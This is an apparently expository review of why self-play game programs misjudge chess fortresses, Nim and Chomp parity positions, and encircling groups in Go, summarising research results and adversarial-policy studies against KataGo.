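Zahavy and colleagues built a test set of 53 positions called the Penrose set. It contains two puzzles by Penrose with many variations, blocked positions that the team composed, and fortresses, several of them from Guid and Bratko. A program searches each position and estimates its value, where a loss is 0, a draw 0.5 and a win 1. It gets credit if its estimate is within 0.25 of the true value. The team also built a Challenge set of 15 puzzles in which the program must find the right moves, in some cases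 to build a fortress.

They wanted to know whether a team of AlphaZero players with different styles would solve more of these puzzles than a single player. One network represents all ten players, and an extra input tells it which player it is. For each player i, the training procedure measures ψⁱ, a record of where the pieces stand on average in that player's games, and finds the most similar other player j. Player i then receives a diversity reward

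r_d = (1 − (‖ψⁱ − ψʲ‖ / ℓ₀)³) φ · (ψⁱ − ψʲ)

where φ describes the current position and ℓ₀ is a chosen distance. If the two players are closer than ℓ₀, the reward favours positions typical of i but not of j, which pushes them apart. Beyond ℓ₀ the sign reverses and pulls them back together. Each player maximises a mixture of this reward and the result of the game, except player 0, which cares only about the result.

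The table gives the solve rates of the fully trained players with 100 million simulations per position. Stockfish 15 and Crystal, a version of Stockfish with added fortress-detection code, had 20 minutes per move.

| Program or method | Penrose set | Challenge set |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard AlphaZero | 45.3% | 30.0% |
| Player 0 of the diverse team | 50.3% | 42.2% |
| Diverse team, answer chosen from search statistics | 49.7% | 42.2% |
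| Diverse team, at least one player correct | 54.7% | 53.3% |
| Stockfish 15 | 56.6% | 51.3% |
| Crystal 4.1 | 58.5% | 53.3% |
| Answering "draw" every time | 86.8% | – |

Diversity helped only a little on the Penrose set. Player 0 did about five points better than standard AlphaZero, and choosing among all ten players added nothing. The 54.7% figure counts a position as solved if at least one player got it right, so reaching it in practice would require knowing the answer in advance to pick the right player.

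The last row follows from the solutions that Zahavy and colleagues list, in which 46 of the 53 positions are draws. A program that always answered "draw" would have beaten every program in the table by a wide margin. This shows how strongly these evaluators lean towards a decisive result when one side has much more material. Because most of the positions are draws, a high score on this set is weak evidence of understanding unless the program also gets the seven wins and losses right.

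Crystal's advantage over Stockfish was much larger with less time. At two minutes per move, it solved 54.5% of the Penrose set and Stockfish 15 solved 42.3%. Crystal also prunes its search less aggressively, so fortress detection may not explain the whole gap.

Changing the starting positions of self-play games had a far larger effect than diversity. Using a faster training set-up that produces weaker players, Zahavy and colleagues started half of the games from puzzle positions, without giving the program any solutions. Its solve rate on the Penrose set rose from 3.64% to 96.23%. Always answering "draw" would score lower, so the network had also learned to identify some of the wins and losses. Evidently a network of this kind can represent these fortresses, but standard self-play doesn't provide the experience it needs to learn them.

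The program's training did not carry over to new kinds of fortress. After training on 36 positions from the set, it solved 88.24% of 17 others chosen at random, but many of these were close variants of training positions, and always answering "draw" would be expected to solve about 87%. A harder test held back the Penrose position described above and all its variations. The program trained on the other 36 positions, most of them drawn fortresses or blockades, and solved only 11.76% of the held-back positions, while always answering "draw" would have solved 88%. The network had learned to recognise particular blockades, but apparently not the general fact that a side with no way through cannot win.

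The team raised the solve rate on the practised positions to 100% by also starting some games with the fifty-move counter at 20, 40, 60 or 80 plies. A game that begins at 80 is drawn after 20 more plies without a capture or pawn move, which leaves the defender little time to go wrong. This gives the network a clear example of a draw in a structure that also appears in its games with the counter at zero. Kappe reported a similar effect in *Leela endgame training?*, using a network trained only on endgames. After he set the counter at random in 10% of the starting positions, the network's scores for drawn endings fell from around 2.5 to around 0.2.

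### Leela against perfect play

Tablebases allow a much larger test, though only of positions with few pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller ran Leela on every non-trivial ending with three or four pieces and counted a mistake whenever its move turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A strong network from 2021, running 400 simulations per move, made no mistakes with three pieces. In about 4.7 million positions with king and pawn against king and pawn, it made 20,884 mistakes without search and 423 with search.

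Drawn positions were often easier for the network than won ones, but not in queen-against-rook endings. Only 3.4% of those positions are draws, and the network without search made errors in 2.01% of the draws, compared with 0.15% of the wins. Haque and colleagues also found that the network made more errors in groups of positions that were rare in the tablebase. They proposed checking how often such positions occur in the training games, to test whether a lack of examples explains the errors.

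In one of their examples, an error in the value output misled the search. Two king moves won and a third only drew, but the network gave the drawing move an initial value of 0.91 and the better of the winning moves 0.85. The search chose the drawing move until it had run about 12,000 simulations. It recovered because the winning line led to positions that the network scored more accurately, which can't happen in a fortress because the attacker has no winning line.

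Sadmine and colleagues later compared Leela with Stockfish 15.1 on endings with three to five pieces. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.07% of drawn positions and Stockfish in 1.67%. Their error rates in won positions were closer, at 1.32% and 1.47%. The researchers conclude that draws are easier for Leela to predict, but its advantage on draws was inconsistent. Leela did better than Stockfish on draws in all seven four-piece endings but worse in four of the six five-piece ones. The team also ran Stockfish at a reduced strength setting of 2850 Elo.

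Both studies graded engines on their moves, not on the scores they gave positions, so an engine that held a drawn ending perfectly while scoring it as lost would have made no mistakes. Tablebases also don't cover crowded blockades or some other kinds of position that depend on an exact property. For example, *Impartial Games* (2022) describes chess positions in which Leela misses a win that depends on parity.

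### Stockfish and Leela in 2025 and 2026

Stockfish 18 was released on 31 January 2026 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260131-1146*, 2026). In the announcement, its developers wrote that it could "evaluate fortresses significantly better than previous versions", but they gave no results on a set of fortresses. It gained up to 46 Elo points over its predecessor, though that figure reflects all its changes, and fortresses are rare in ordinary games.

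The developers attribute the improvement to changes in the search, including correction history, which records how far searches have moved the evaluator's scores. Next Chess Move's *Introduce static evaluation correction history* explains that the original version grouped positions by pawn structure. In a blocked position the pawns hardly move, so nearly every line the engine searches would share one entry. Lines that end in repetition or stalemate could therefore lower the scores of the others. This would explain an improvement in some fortresses, but it is inferred from the design, and the developers did not measure it. Xu (2024), in *Dev Builds » 20240917-1901*, describes further records grouped by the placement of other pieces.

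Stockfish 18 also gave the network new inputs for threats. The code description Pohl posted in *Stockfish TI is coming* in November 2025 defines them as pairs of pieces with their squares. The network therefore receives some relations between pieces directly instead of having to compute them in its few layers.

VandeVondele (2026), in *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802*, released Stockfish 19 on 5 September 2026. Its announcement doesn't mention fortresses, but three of the changes could matter for them:

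- The network now has inputs for pairs of pawns, and interlocked pawns are what close most blocked positions.
- The developers used a strong Leela network to rescore all of the hundreds of billions of training positions. Version 18 had already used Leela's evaluations of more than 100 billion positions. If Leela scores a fortress as a draw, Stockfish's small network can learn that judgement, as far as its size allows.
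- The engine no longer has a second, smaller network. Stockfish had introduced it in version 16.1, in 2024, to score easily decided positions quickly. A fortress with a large difference in material looks easily decided, so the weaker network may have been scoring exactly the positions that needed the better one. Stockfish's announcement of version 19 confirms only that removing it helped in positions where it had performed poorly.

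Leela's recent progress is harder to date. In December 2025, users of a chess programming forum were trying a newer network, BT5. According to its file name, it has the same width, depth and number of attention heads as CF-240M. In the thread *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz*, Ham, a correspondence grandmaster who wanted the network for analysis, asked whether there was compelling evidence that it was better than its predecessor, BT4.

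*Lc0 Status Update* (Jung, 2026), posted on 25 April 2026, reports faster search code and a rewritten training system. It does not mention fortresses. When the developers put BT4 back into the self-play loop, it only returned to its previous strength, and a server failure had interrupted training since January. One idea under consideration is a "blunderbase" that would analyse positions automatically. If the developers used it to start self-play games from positions that Leela had misjudged, this would resemble the experiment in which practice raised AlphaZero's solve rate on the Penrose set to 96%.

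## Parity in Nim and Chomp: invariants that give no partial signal

A neural network that cannot verify a blockade can still learn to recognise signs of one. Locked pawns, or an attacker whose bishops all move on the same colour, make a draw more likely, so the network can gradually improve its scores for fortresses. Nim has almost no such signs. Its invariant takes a few seconds to calculate, but a player who leaves out one heap may learn nothing about who is winning.

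### The nim-sum of one position

Take five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 objects. A move removes any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. In binary, the heaps are:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Nim-sum** | **1** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

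A digit of the nim-sum is 1 if its column contains an odd number of ones. Here the nim-sum is 1011, or 8 + 2 + 1 = 11, so the player to move can win by making it zero. To do this, the player replaces a heap x with x ⊕ 11, where ⊕ is binary addition without carrying. The move is legal only if the result is smaller than x. The heaps would become 10, 8, 14, 14 and 2 respectively. Only the last heap shrinks, so the only winning move takes 7 objects from the heap of 9.

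Taking 8 instead looks almost the same but loses. It leaves heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 1, and the opponent can remove the heap of 3 to leave two pairs of equal heaps, which have a nim-sum of zero.

A column's parity is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones. Evaluating a Nim position therefore requires getting the parity of every column right.

### Hiding one heap

Suppose every heap holds either 0 or 1 objects, with equal probability. The player to move loses if the number of ones is even. If we hide one heap, the number of ones is equally likely to be odd or even, whatever the other heaps contain. Seeing 99 heaps out of 100 is therefore no more useful for predicting the winner than seeing none. Zhou and Riis call this property statistical neutrality in *Impartial Games*, their study of self-play in Nim.

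With larger heaps, hiding one bit is not enough, because the other columns may already show that the nim-sum is not zero, but hiding a whole heap can be enough. The smallest board in *Impartial Games* starts with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, so it has 2 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 10 = 3,840 possible positions. If we hide the last heap, the nim-sum of the other four is between 0 and 7, and the position is lost only if the hidden heap has exactly that size. The hidden heap has ten possible sizes, so if all positions are equally likely, the chance of a lost position is one in ten whatever the visible heaps contain.

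If you cover one random square of a chessboard, you can usually still see most of the evidence about who is winning. If the visible pieces put White a rook ahead, White is probably winning, though fortresses are exceptions. An approximate evaluator like Shannon's can add up many such signs. In Nim, a partial view of the board may give no evidence about who is winning.

### Why gradient descent gets little help

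Gradient descent makes small changes to a network's parameters that reduce its average error. This works badly if a partly correct function does no better than guessing, because small changes then have almost no effect on the error.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove a version of this. They write each input xᵢ as +1 or −1, so that the parity of a set of inputs S is the product

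p_S(x) = ∏ xᵢ, over all i in S

A network with one hidden layer of |S| + 1 units can compute the parity of the inputs in S exactly. But when training starts from standard random parameters, the gradient is exponentially small in |S| almost everywhere. With a little random noise added at each step, the parameters change almost as if there were no gradient, so training needs exponentially many steps to make progress. Older results showed only that every method of a certain kind fails on some parity, whereas this result applies to any particular parity over enough inputs, including the parity of all of them. The result assumes uniformly random inputs, one hidden layer and a simple linear loss. With ordinary settings, its constants also require far more inputs than a small Nim board has.

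Parity can be hard to learn even when there are no false minima where training gets stuck. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) studies a different kind of model, a tree tensor network, for which the parity of all the inputs creates no such minima. Even so, further progress may be very difficult once the model has learned half of the parity.

The choice of training examples can make parity much easier to learn. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) reports that an LSTM, a network that reads its input one item at a time and carries a memory forward, learned the parity of random 20-bit strings perfectly with only 16 units. The paper also describes a comparison in which an LSTM failed when trained on 100,000 strings of 50 bits but succeeded with the same number of strings of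 lengths from 1 to 50. The short strings provide a partial signal that the 50-bit strings lack.

Self-play in Nim provides something similar, because the heaps shrink during every game. It also produces wrong labels, since a won position counts as lost if the player blunders and loses. When Zhou and Riis imitated this with strings of mixed difficulty, the LSTM failed to learn parity on 100-bit strings if more than 5% of the labels were wrong.

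### Self-play on five, six and seven heaps

*Impartial Games* (*Machine Learning*, 2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on three Nim boards. The first had five heaps, the second added a heap of 11, and the third added a further heap of 13. An LSTM produced both the policy and the value, and the programs ran 50, 60 or 100 search simulations per move, depending on the board. The paper counted the value as correct if it was positive in a won position and negative in a lost one.

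For any sizes of the other heaps, at most one size of the largest heap makes the nim-sum zero. The last column of the table follows from this and gives the accuracy of always answering "won", assuming all positions are equally likely.

| Heaps | Positions | Accuracy of the value network | Always answering "won" |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% | over 91% |
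| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | over 92% |

Giving the same answer for every position would have matched the networks' result for five heaps. The results for six and seven heaps come from 10,000 randomly sampled positions each. If the sampling was uniform, the networks did much worse on these than a constant answer would have.

We would expect a score near 50% if the values were close to zero and their signs were more or less arbitrary. On the opening seven-heap board, the network did value every resulting position at close to zero, and its policy rated all the moves about equally.

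A value close to zero may even be correct for the network's training target, the average result of self-play. If two players choose almost at random on a large board, the player to move wins about half the time whatever the nim-sum is. A network that predicts zero has then learned its target but nothing about perfect play. In the experiments, the training loss fell even as accuracy against the nim-sum got worse on larger boards.

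### A winning move that search abandoned

On the position worked out above, with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the five-heap program failed to find the winning move after more than 4 million simulations. *Impartial Games* reports that the policy gave a probability of 97.4% to taking 8 from the last heap, although the value network correctly scored that move as losing, at −0.99. The winning move, taking 7 from that heap, had received one visit after 64 simulations (1.56%), still only one after 65,536 (0.0015%), and about nine after 4.2 million.

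The paper attributes this failure to the policy's confidence in the wrong move, but its figures suggest that the value network was also at fault. The search favours moves that have led to high values as well as moves with high policy probabilities, and the four moves with the highest policy probabilities had estimated winning chances of only 0.14% to 12.5%. If the value network had recognised that taking 7 left the opponent in a lost position, one visit would have made that move look far better than these four, and the search would have returned to it.

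A network that rates nearly every position as won for the player to move would make this mistake. It would correctly rate the position after taking 8 as won for the opponent, but it would give the same rating to the position after taking 7, which is lost for the opponent. Its accuracy over all positions could still be 90%.

Search can sometimes overcome a misleading policy. In a six-heap position where the policy assigned a probability of only 47.4% to its top-ranked losing move, the winning move received over half of the visits after 65,536 simulations and 99.1% after 4.2 million. On the opening seven-heap board, the program found none of the winning moves with the same number of simulations. These moves take 3 from the heap of 9, 7 from the heap of 11, or 11 from the heap of 13. The paper lists the first as taking 7 from the heap of 9, which leaves a nim-sum of 4, but the other two moves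 also received very few visits.

### Champions and experts

The five-heap program opened correctly with a probability of 97.9%, and the six-heap program with 92.8%. Zhou and Riis distinguish this kind of success from general knowledge of the game by calling a player a champion if it gets the best possible result from the standard starting position against any opponent, and an expert if it finds a best move in every legal position.

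Their example is a Nim board with one heap of 2 and many heaps of 1, say a hundred. The first player wins by taking the whole heap of 2. After that, every move removes one heap of 1, so neither player has a real choice and the first player takes the last object. A program can become a champion on this board by memorising one move. But if we remove some of the heaps of 1 before the game starts, an expert has to compute the parity of the number that remain, taking both objects from the heap of 2 if it is even and only one if it is odd.

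Game results test only whether a program is a champion. The programs' Elo ratings against their own earlier versions rose quickly on five heaps and more slowly on six, and levelled off on seven after about 420 rounds of training. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows* (2026), Riis concludes more generally that strong performance doesn't prove a system has learned the underlying principle.

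### Lookup tables and a game without parity

*Impartial Games* reports two further experiments designed to separate the network's weaknesses from those of self-play. One replaced the five-heap network with lookup tables, which store a separate policy and value for every position and so don't have to generalise. The policy table reached about 80% accuracy, roughly twice the policy network's score. The paper concludes that the main obstacle on this board is the network's difficulty with parity rather than self-play.

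That conclusion fits the results for moves better than those for values, because the value table also reached about 80%, no better than the value network. The researchers suggest that predicting a single number generalises more easily than predicting a move. Alternatively, the measure may have been too weak to tell the table and the network apart, since always answering "won" would have scored 90%. Neither result shows that the evaluator could identify positions with a nim-sum of zero, which a winning player needs to reach.

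The claim that value networks fail on parity therefore rests mainly on the drop in accuracy with six and seven heaps. The lookup-table experiment covered only five heaps, and on the larger boards poor play could have made the value targets uninformative for a table too. Reporting accuracy separately for won and lost positions would be a more informative test.

The other experiment changed the rules so that each player could remove objects only from their own heaps. One player had heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other had heaps of 3 and 7. A player with no objects left to take loses, so the best plan is to take one object at a time. The same kind of network learned this within ten rounds of training.

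This shows that the training code and board encoding can work. It does not isolate the effect of parity, because the new game is easier in other ways too. Taking one object from any of your heaps is right on every turn, so the network could ignore most of the board. A closer comparison would be a game without parity in which the best move still depended on every heap.

A chess position in the same paper also shows a difference between choosing moves and estimating values. It imitates a Nim board with heaps of 3 and 2, where a move takes one or two objects. Leela's policy gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and only 20.7% to the winning one. Its value network evaluated both moves correctly, giving them winning chances of 18.4% and 90.3%, and the search corrected the policy after three positions. The pattern is too small to show that the value network could handle parity on a larger scale.

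### A limit on shallow networks

*Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (Riis, 2024) proves that networks of a certain restricted kind, however they are trained, cannot choose winning moves in Nim on boards of every size.

Each unit in these networks outputs 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. The inputs are bits, some possibly flipped, and the weights are non-negative multiples of 1/D. The threshold is at most W/D, where W and D don't depend on the size of the board. Each active input with a nonzero weight adds at least 1/D to the sum, so whenever a unit outputs 1, some group of at most W active inputs is enough to reach the threshold. We can therefore replace the unit with a list of these small groups and output 1 when every input in at least one group is active.

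If the network also has a fixed number of layers and its size grows only polynomially with input length, this replacement turns it into an AC⁰ circuit, which uses AND, OR and NOT gates in a fixed number of layers. Complexity theorists proved in the 1980s that such circuits cannot compute parity for inputs of every length.

To apply this to Nim, Riis uses positions with one heap of 2 and many other heaps of 0 or 1. The only winning move takes two objects from the heap of 2 if the number of heaps of 1 is even, and one object if it is odd, so a network that always found the move would be computing parity. The limit doesn't apply to the values of these positions, because they are all won and a constant value would be correct. It does apply to values when every heap is 0 or 1, since the result then depends only on the parity.

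Riis stresses that the theorem's assumptions are narrow. They exclude ordinary networks, which add up many positive and negative contributions and can have thresholds that grow with the number of inputs. The small network in Shoshani and Shamir computes parity exactly with one hidden layer, so it lies outside his model. The LSTM in *Impartial Games* also lies outside it, because it performs more steps as its input gets longer, so the theorem cannot explain why that LSTM failed. The theorem also doesn't apply to any single board size, because a large enough network could store all the answers.

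### Three ways round the limit

Riis describes three changes that let networks with simple components play Nim perfectly, at least under certain conditions. Each gives the network extra information or processing time.

If a network is also shown the previous position, it can restore a nim-sum of zero by comparing two versions of one heap and matching the difference in another. Suppose a player leaves heaps of 3, 5 and 6, which have a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent reduces the 5 to 4. The change is 5 ⊕ 4 = 1. The player can restore the zero by making an equal change elsewhere, for example reducing 3 to 2, since 3 ⊕ 2 = 1. This works only if the earlier nim-sum was zero, so it does not tell the player how to reach zero in the first place.

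Riis tested the idea on boards with 20 heaps of up to 15 objects, using a million examples with exactly correct moves. A network that saw only the current position chose a winning move about 8% of the time, while one that also saw the previous position did so 99.99% of the time. Queen Mary University of London's *NIM*, an online demonstration, describes the 8% result as near chance. The paper has no measured baseline, but a rough count supports that description. Such a board has about 150 legal moves on average, of which around ten win, so a random legal move would win about 7% of the time.

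Even the successful network stayed near 54% accuracy for a while before improving sharply. At one checkpoint during that plateau, it made 46,206 errors on 100,000 test positions, and in all but two of them only the lowest binary digit of the change was wrong. This was a single training run, and the two-position network had somewhat more parameters, but the gap in accuracy is very large.

**Playing the game out by several fixed rules.** In this method both players repeatedly take the same number of objects from the first heap that has enough, then take one at a time when no heap does. The program records only who wins, which depends on whether the number of moves was odd or even. Applied to 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, four such rules give the whole nim-sum:

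| Objects taken at a time | Total moves | Digit of the nim-sum |
|---|---:|---|
| 1 | 23, odd | 1s digit is 1 |
| 2 | 14, even | 2s digit is the same as the 1s digit: 1 |
| 4 | 11, odd | 4s digit differs from the 1s digit: 0 |
| 8 | 16, even | 8s digit is the same as the 1s digit: 1 |

Each move follows a simple rule, and the parity comes from the length of the game. Riis trained a network to imitate four such rules on 20-heap boards. The network correctly classified all 2,000 test positions as won or lost, compared with 76.8% for a single rule. Two of the four imitated rules gave the wrong winner in about a quarter of the positions, but a position counts as won if any of the games has an odd length, so these errors did not affect the final answers.

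A recurrent network can keep a running nim-sum s and replace it with s ⊕ x after reading each heap of size x. Each update is simple, but the number of updates grows with the number of heaps. Riis proves that this works but reports no training experiments for it. The LSTM in *Impartial Games* could in principle have computed the nim-sum this way, but it apparently did not learn to on the larger boards.

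### Chomp and Connect Four

Chomp has the same kind of invariant as Nim but no known short formula for it. Players start with a rectangular grid of squares and take turns choosing a square and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned square in the top left corner loses.

In Chomp, the first player can win on any rectangle with more than one square. If removing only the bottom right square is a losing start, the opponent has a winning reply. The first player could have opened with that reply instead, because it would have removed the bottom right square too and left the same position. This proves that a winning move exists without identifying it.

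To find it, a solver computes the Grundy number g(s) of each position s:

g(s) = the smallest non-negative whole number that is not the Grundy number of any position one move away

In both Nim and Chomp, a position s is lost for the player to move exactly when its Grundy number g(s) is 0. In Nim, g(s) is the nim-sum. The Chomp solver has to work up from smaller positions to find g(s), so the invariant is equally exact but hard to read from the board.

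*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (Kong, Ram and Yu, 2026) compares AlphaZero-style programs with exact solvers for Chomp and Connect Four. On square Chomp boards, the standard program played perfectly in the games shown. It opened with the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, leaving one row and one column of equal length, and then copied each of its opponent's moves on the other side. The position after the opening is equivalent to Nim with two equal heaps, where the invariant is that the heaps match.

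On rectangles one square wider than they were high, the program failed from the opening move. Kong and colleagues tried two remedies. One version received the three most recent positions instead of only the latest. The other received extra policy training on positions from the program's own games, with the best moves marked by the solver. The table shows how often each version chose a best move during 60 games, counting only positions where the solver defines one.

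| Game | Standard program | Three positions as input | Extra training from solver |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 48.3% | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 46.3% | 100% |
| Connect Four | 78.5% | – | 84.9% |

The extra training made all 60 games perfect on the larger Chomp board and 34 of 60 on the smaller one. None of the Connect Four games was perfect, but the average first mistake came about four moves later.

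The program that played perfect games from the start was still closer to a champion than an expert. In a small sample of positions reached by random moves on the 10×11 board, it found a best move in 29 out of 35, or 82.9%. On the 9×10 board, the corresponding program found one in all 34 positions, though its full games were less consistent. These samples are too small to rank the two programs, but the six errors show that the 10×11 program did not play perfectly from every position.

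The failure of the version that saw recent positions is weak evidence against Riis's method. Kong and colleagues point out that one Chomp move can remove a large two-dimensional area, so comparing two boards doesn't reveal a simple difference to match. Riis's method also requires an earlier position with a value of zero, and this version's opening move typically broke that condition.

### Representation or supervision

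Zhou and Riis attribute the failures mainly to the difficulty neural networks have with parity. Kong and colleagues suggest that self-play gives too weak a training signal, a problem that also matters in Go. When they changed only the training signal, a program that had missed half of the best moves on the 10×11 board played perfectly from the start. The network could evidently represent the necessary moves, at least along the lines it played.

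In Riis's 20-heap experiment, however, better supervision alone did not solve the problem. The network whose input was a single position trained on a million correctly labeled examples and still did little better than choosing legal moves at random.

The size of the games may explain much of the difference. A 10×11 Chomp board has only 352,716 positions. The programs trained on 7,000 self-play games of perhaps 25 moves each, so they could cover a good part of the relevant positions and memorise many of the best moves. A Nim board with 20 heaps of up to 15 objects has about 10²⁴ positions. A million examples cover almost none of them, so the network has to learn a general rule.

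The evidence on both sides is also weaker than the headline results suggest. The standard Chomp programs had only ten rounds of training, compared with 500 for the five-heap Nim program, and more self-play might have improved them. The solver-trained Chomp programs learned which moves to play from the solver, but their value networks still learned from self-play results. On the 9×10 board, the solver-trained program won from 14% of the positions that were lost under perfect play, because its opponent made a mistake. Those wins would give the value network the wrong label for those positions, even though the program chose a best move 94.8% of the time.

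The two explanations can both be true, since wrong labels do the most damage when each example carries little information. One way to separate them would be to train the LSTM from *Impartial Games* on exact values for the seven-heap board and test it on held-out positions. If it still failed to tell lost positions from won ones, noisy self-play results could not be the whole explanation. If it succeeded, the network's design would no longer be a good explanation for its original 50% accuracy.

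## Encircling groups in Go: a global property judged from local evidence

The strongest Go programs have rated large rings of stones as safe even when the opponent was about to capture them. Here, too, researchers have asked whether the failure comes from the network's design or from self-play, and they have tried changing both.

### Capture, liberties and eyes

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a chain, and the empty points next to a chain are its liberties. When a player fills the last liberty of an enemy chain, the whole chain comes off the board. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Whoever controls more of the board wins.

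An eye is an empty point or small area that one player's stones surround. Suppose a black chain has only two liberties left, each a separate one-point eye. White would have to fill both to capture it, but a white stone in either eye would have no liberties, and most rules forbid such a move. A chain with only one eye is in danger, since White can fill its outside liberties and then play in the eye. That last move is legal because it captures the chain. Players call a group of one or more chains alive if the opponent cannot capture it against correct defence.

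Other fights can be decided by counting liberties. If two opposing chains surround each other and neither has an eye, the first to run out of liberties is captured. In the simplest race, the chains share no liberties. A black chain with four liberties then loses to a white chain with six, even if Black moves first, because White needs four moves to capture and Black needs six. Each pair of moves removes one liberty from each chain, so White can keep a lead of two until the capture. That lead is an invariant that a player can find by counting.

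### Benson's test for unconditional life

In *Life in the Game of Go* (1976), David Benson gave an algorithm that finds every chain the opponent can never capture, even if its owner passes at every turn. To test Black's chains, we first divide all the points without a black stone into regions, so that points connected along the lines belong to the same region. A region may contain white stones. It is vital to a black chain if every empty point in it is a liberty of that chain. The algorithm then repeats two steps:

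1. Remove every black chain that has fewer than two vital regions left.
2. Remove every region that borders a chain removed in step 1.

When neither step removes anything more, the remaining chains are unconditionally alive.

To see why, suppose Black always passes and White eventually captures one of these chains. Consider the first one White captures. White cannot have filled either of its two vital regions completely, because only uncaptured black chains border them and the white stones inside would have had no liberties. Each region therefore still has an empty point, and that point is a liberty of the chain. With at least two liberties, the chain cannot disappear in one move. (This assumes that the rules forbid suicide. If they allow it, the definition of a vital region has to be slightly stricter.)

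Benson also proved the converse, that White can capture any other Black chain if Black keeps passing. The test therefore identifies exactly the chains that survive without any replies from Black, and it does so without looking ahead. This is a stronger kind of safety than a chess fortress has, because in the wrong-bishop ending Black's king must keep choosing the right square.

Few groups in the middle of a game are this safe. Suppose a black chain surrounds four empty points in a row and has no other liberties. It has only one region, so it fails Benson's test, but it is alive. If White plays on one of the two middle points, Black plays on the other and makes two eyes. Most groups that are alive depend on replies like this, so failing the test is weak evidence that a group is in danger. Programs that prove life and death have to combine such tests with search.

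Benson's test also handles loops correctly, where a common rule of thumb fails. In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer describes the rule: an eye is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonal to it. A false eye typically joins two chains, and the opponent can capture one of them from outside because it has no other eye. But if the two chains meet again at a second eye, they form a loop, called a two-headed dragon, in which each chain borders both eyes. Both eyes may look false under the rule, but each is vital to both chains, so the group passes Benson's test.

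### A weak player that beats KataGo

KataGo is an open-source program that learns from self-play, much as AlphaZero does. Its search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversarial policy, a player built only to beat one fixed opponent. They modified AlphaZero's training method so that the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learned only from its own moves, and used KataGo's network in its search to predict KataGo's replies. They could run that network on any position but had no access to its weights. The adversary started from random play, so it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo, then later ones, and finally versions with more and more search.

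The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secured one corner and left stones scattered in KataGo's much larger territory. Under the scoring rules, KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones, even if it could easily have captured them. When KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead. This worked 99.9% of the time against KataGo without search.

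To stop the adversary, the researchers allowed KataGo to pass only when all its legal moves were inside territory that it would keep even if it went on passing. This rule, based on an extension of unconditional life, is an exact static test. It removed the weakness, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

When the team repeated the attack against the modified program, the new adversary learned to exploit rings of stones. In the original version, described on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary forms a group that KataGo surrounds, then surrounds KataGo's ring. KataGo has many opportunities to save the ring but doesn't detect the danger.

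This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unmodified KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate is much stronger than the best human players. Training it took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs. Letting it search beyond 600 visits didn't help, which suggests that it was not winning by calculating further ahead.

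With more search, KataGo lost less often, but the adversary still won most games. It won 82% of 50 games at a million visits per move and 72% of another 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With so few games, the difference between 82% and 72% could be chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large to be. KataGo typically estimated its winning probability at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

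### Other programs and human players

The same adversary, without further training, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low partly because its search still modeled its opponent as KataGo. In the discussion below *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one of the researchers notes that a human who won 3.5% of games against the world's top player would rank in the world's top 250, while this adversary loses to weak amateurs. In the same discussion, Wu reports that he gave ring positions directly to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and that all three badly misjudged them.

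People can learn the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. Human professionals with that advantage would be expected to win practically every game against anyone. According to Wang and colleagues, other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai. The weakness therefore isn't limited to one network or to a few memorised sequences of moves.

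### Counting liberties round a loop

Wu proposed an explanation in his comments on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Like AlphaZero's original network, KataGo's was convolutional and passed information mainly between neighbouring points. He described the algorithms such a network can learn as "basically like a game of telephone". To count a chain's liberties, each stone could add its own liberties to the total arriving from one side and pass the result on to the other side.

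Let lᵢ be the number of liberties next to stone i, and suppose for simplicity that no liberty touches two stones of the chain. The message from stone i to its neighbour j is then

mᵢ→ⱼ = lᵢ + the sum of mₖ→ᵢ over all neighbours k of i except j

In a line of five stones with 1, 0, 2, 0 and 1 liberties, the middle stone receives a total of 1 from each side and adds its own 2, giving the correct count of 4. The method works for any chain that branches but never forms a loop, because every message starts at a dead end.

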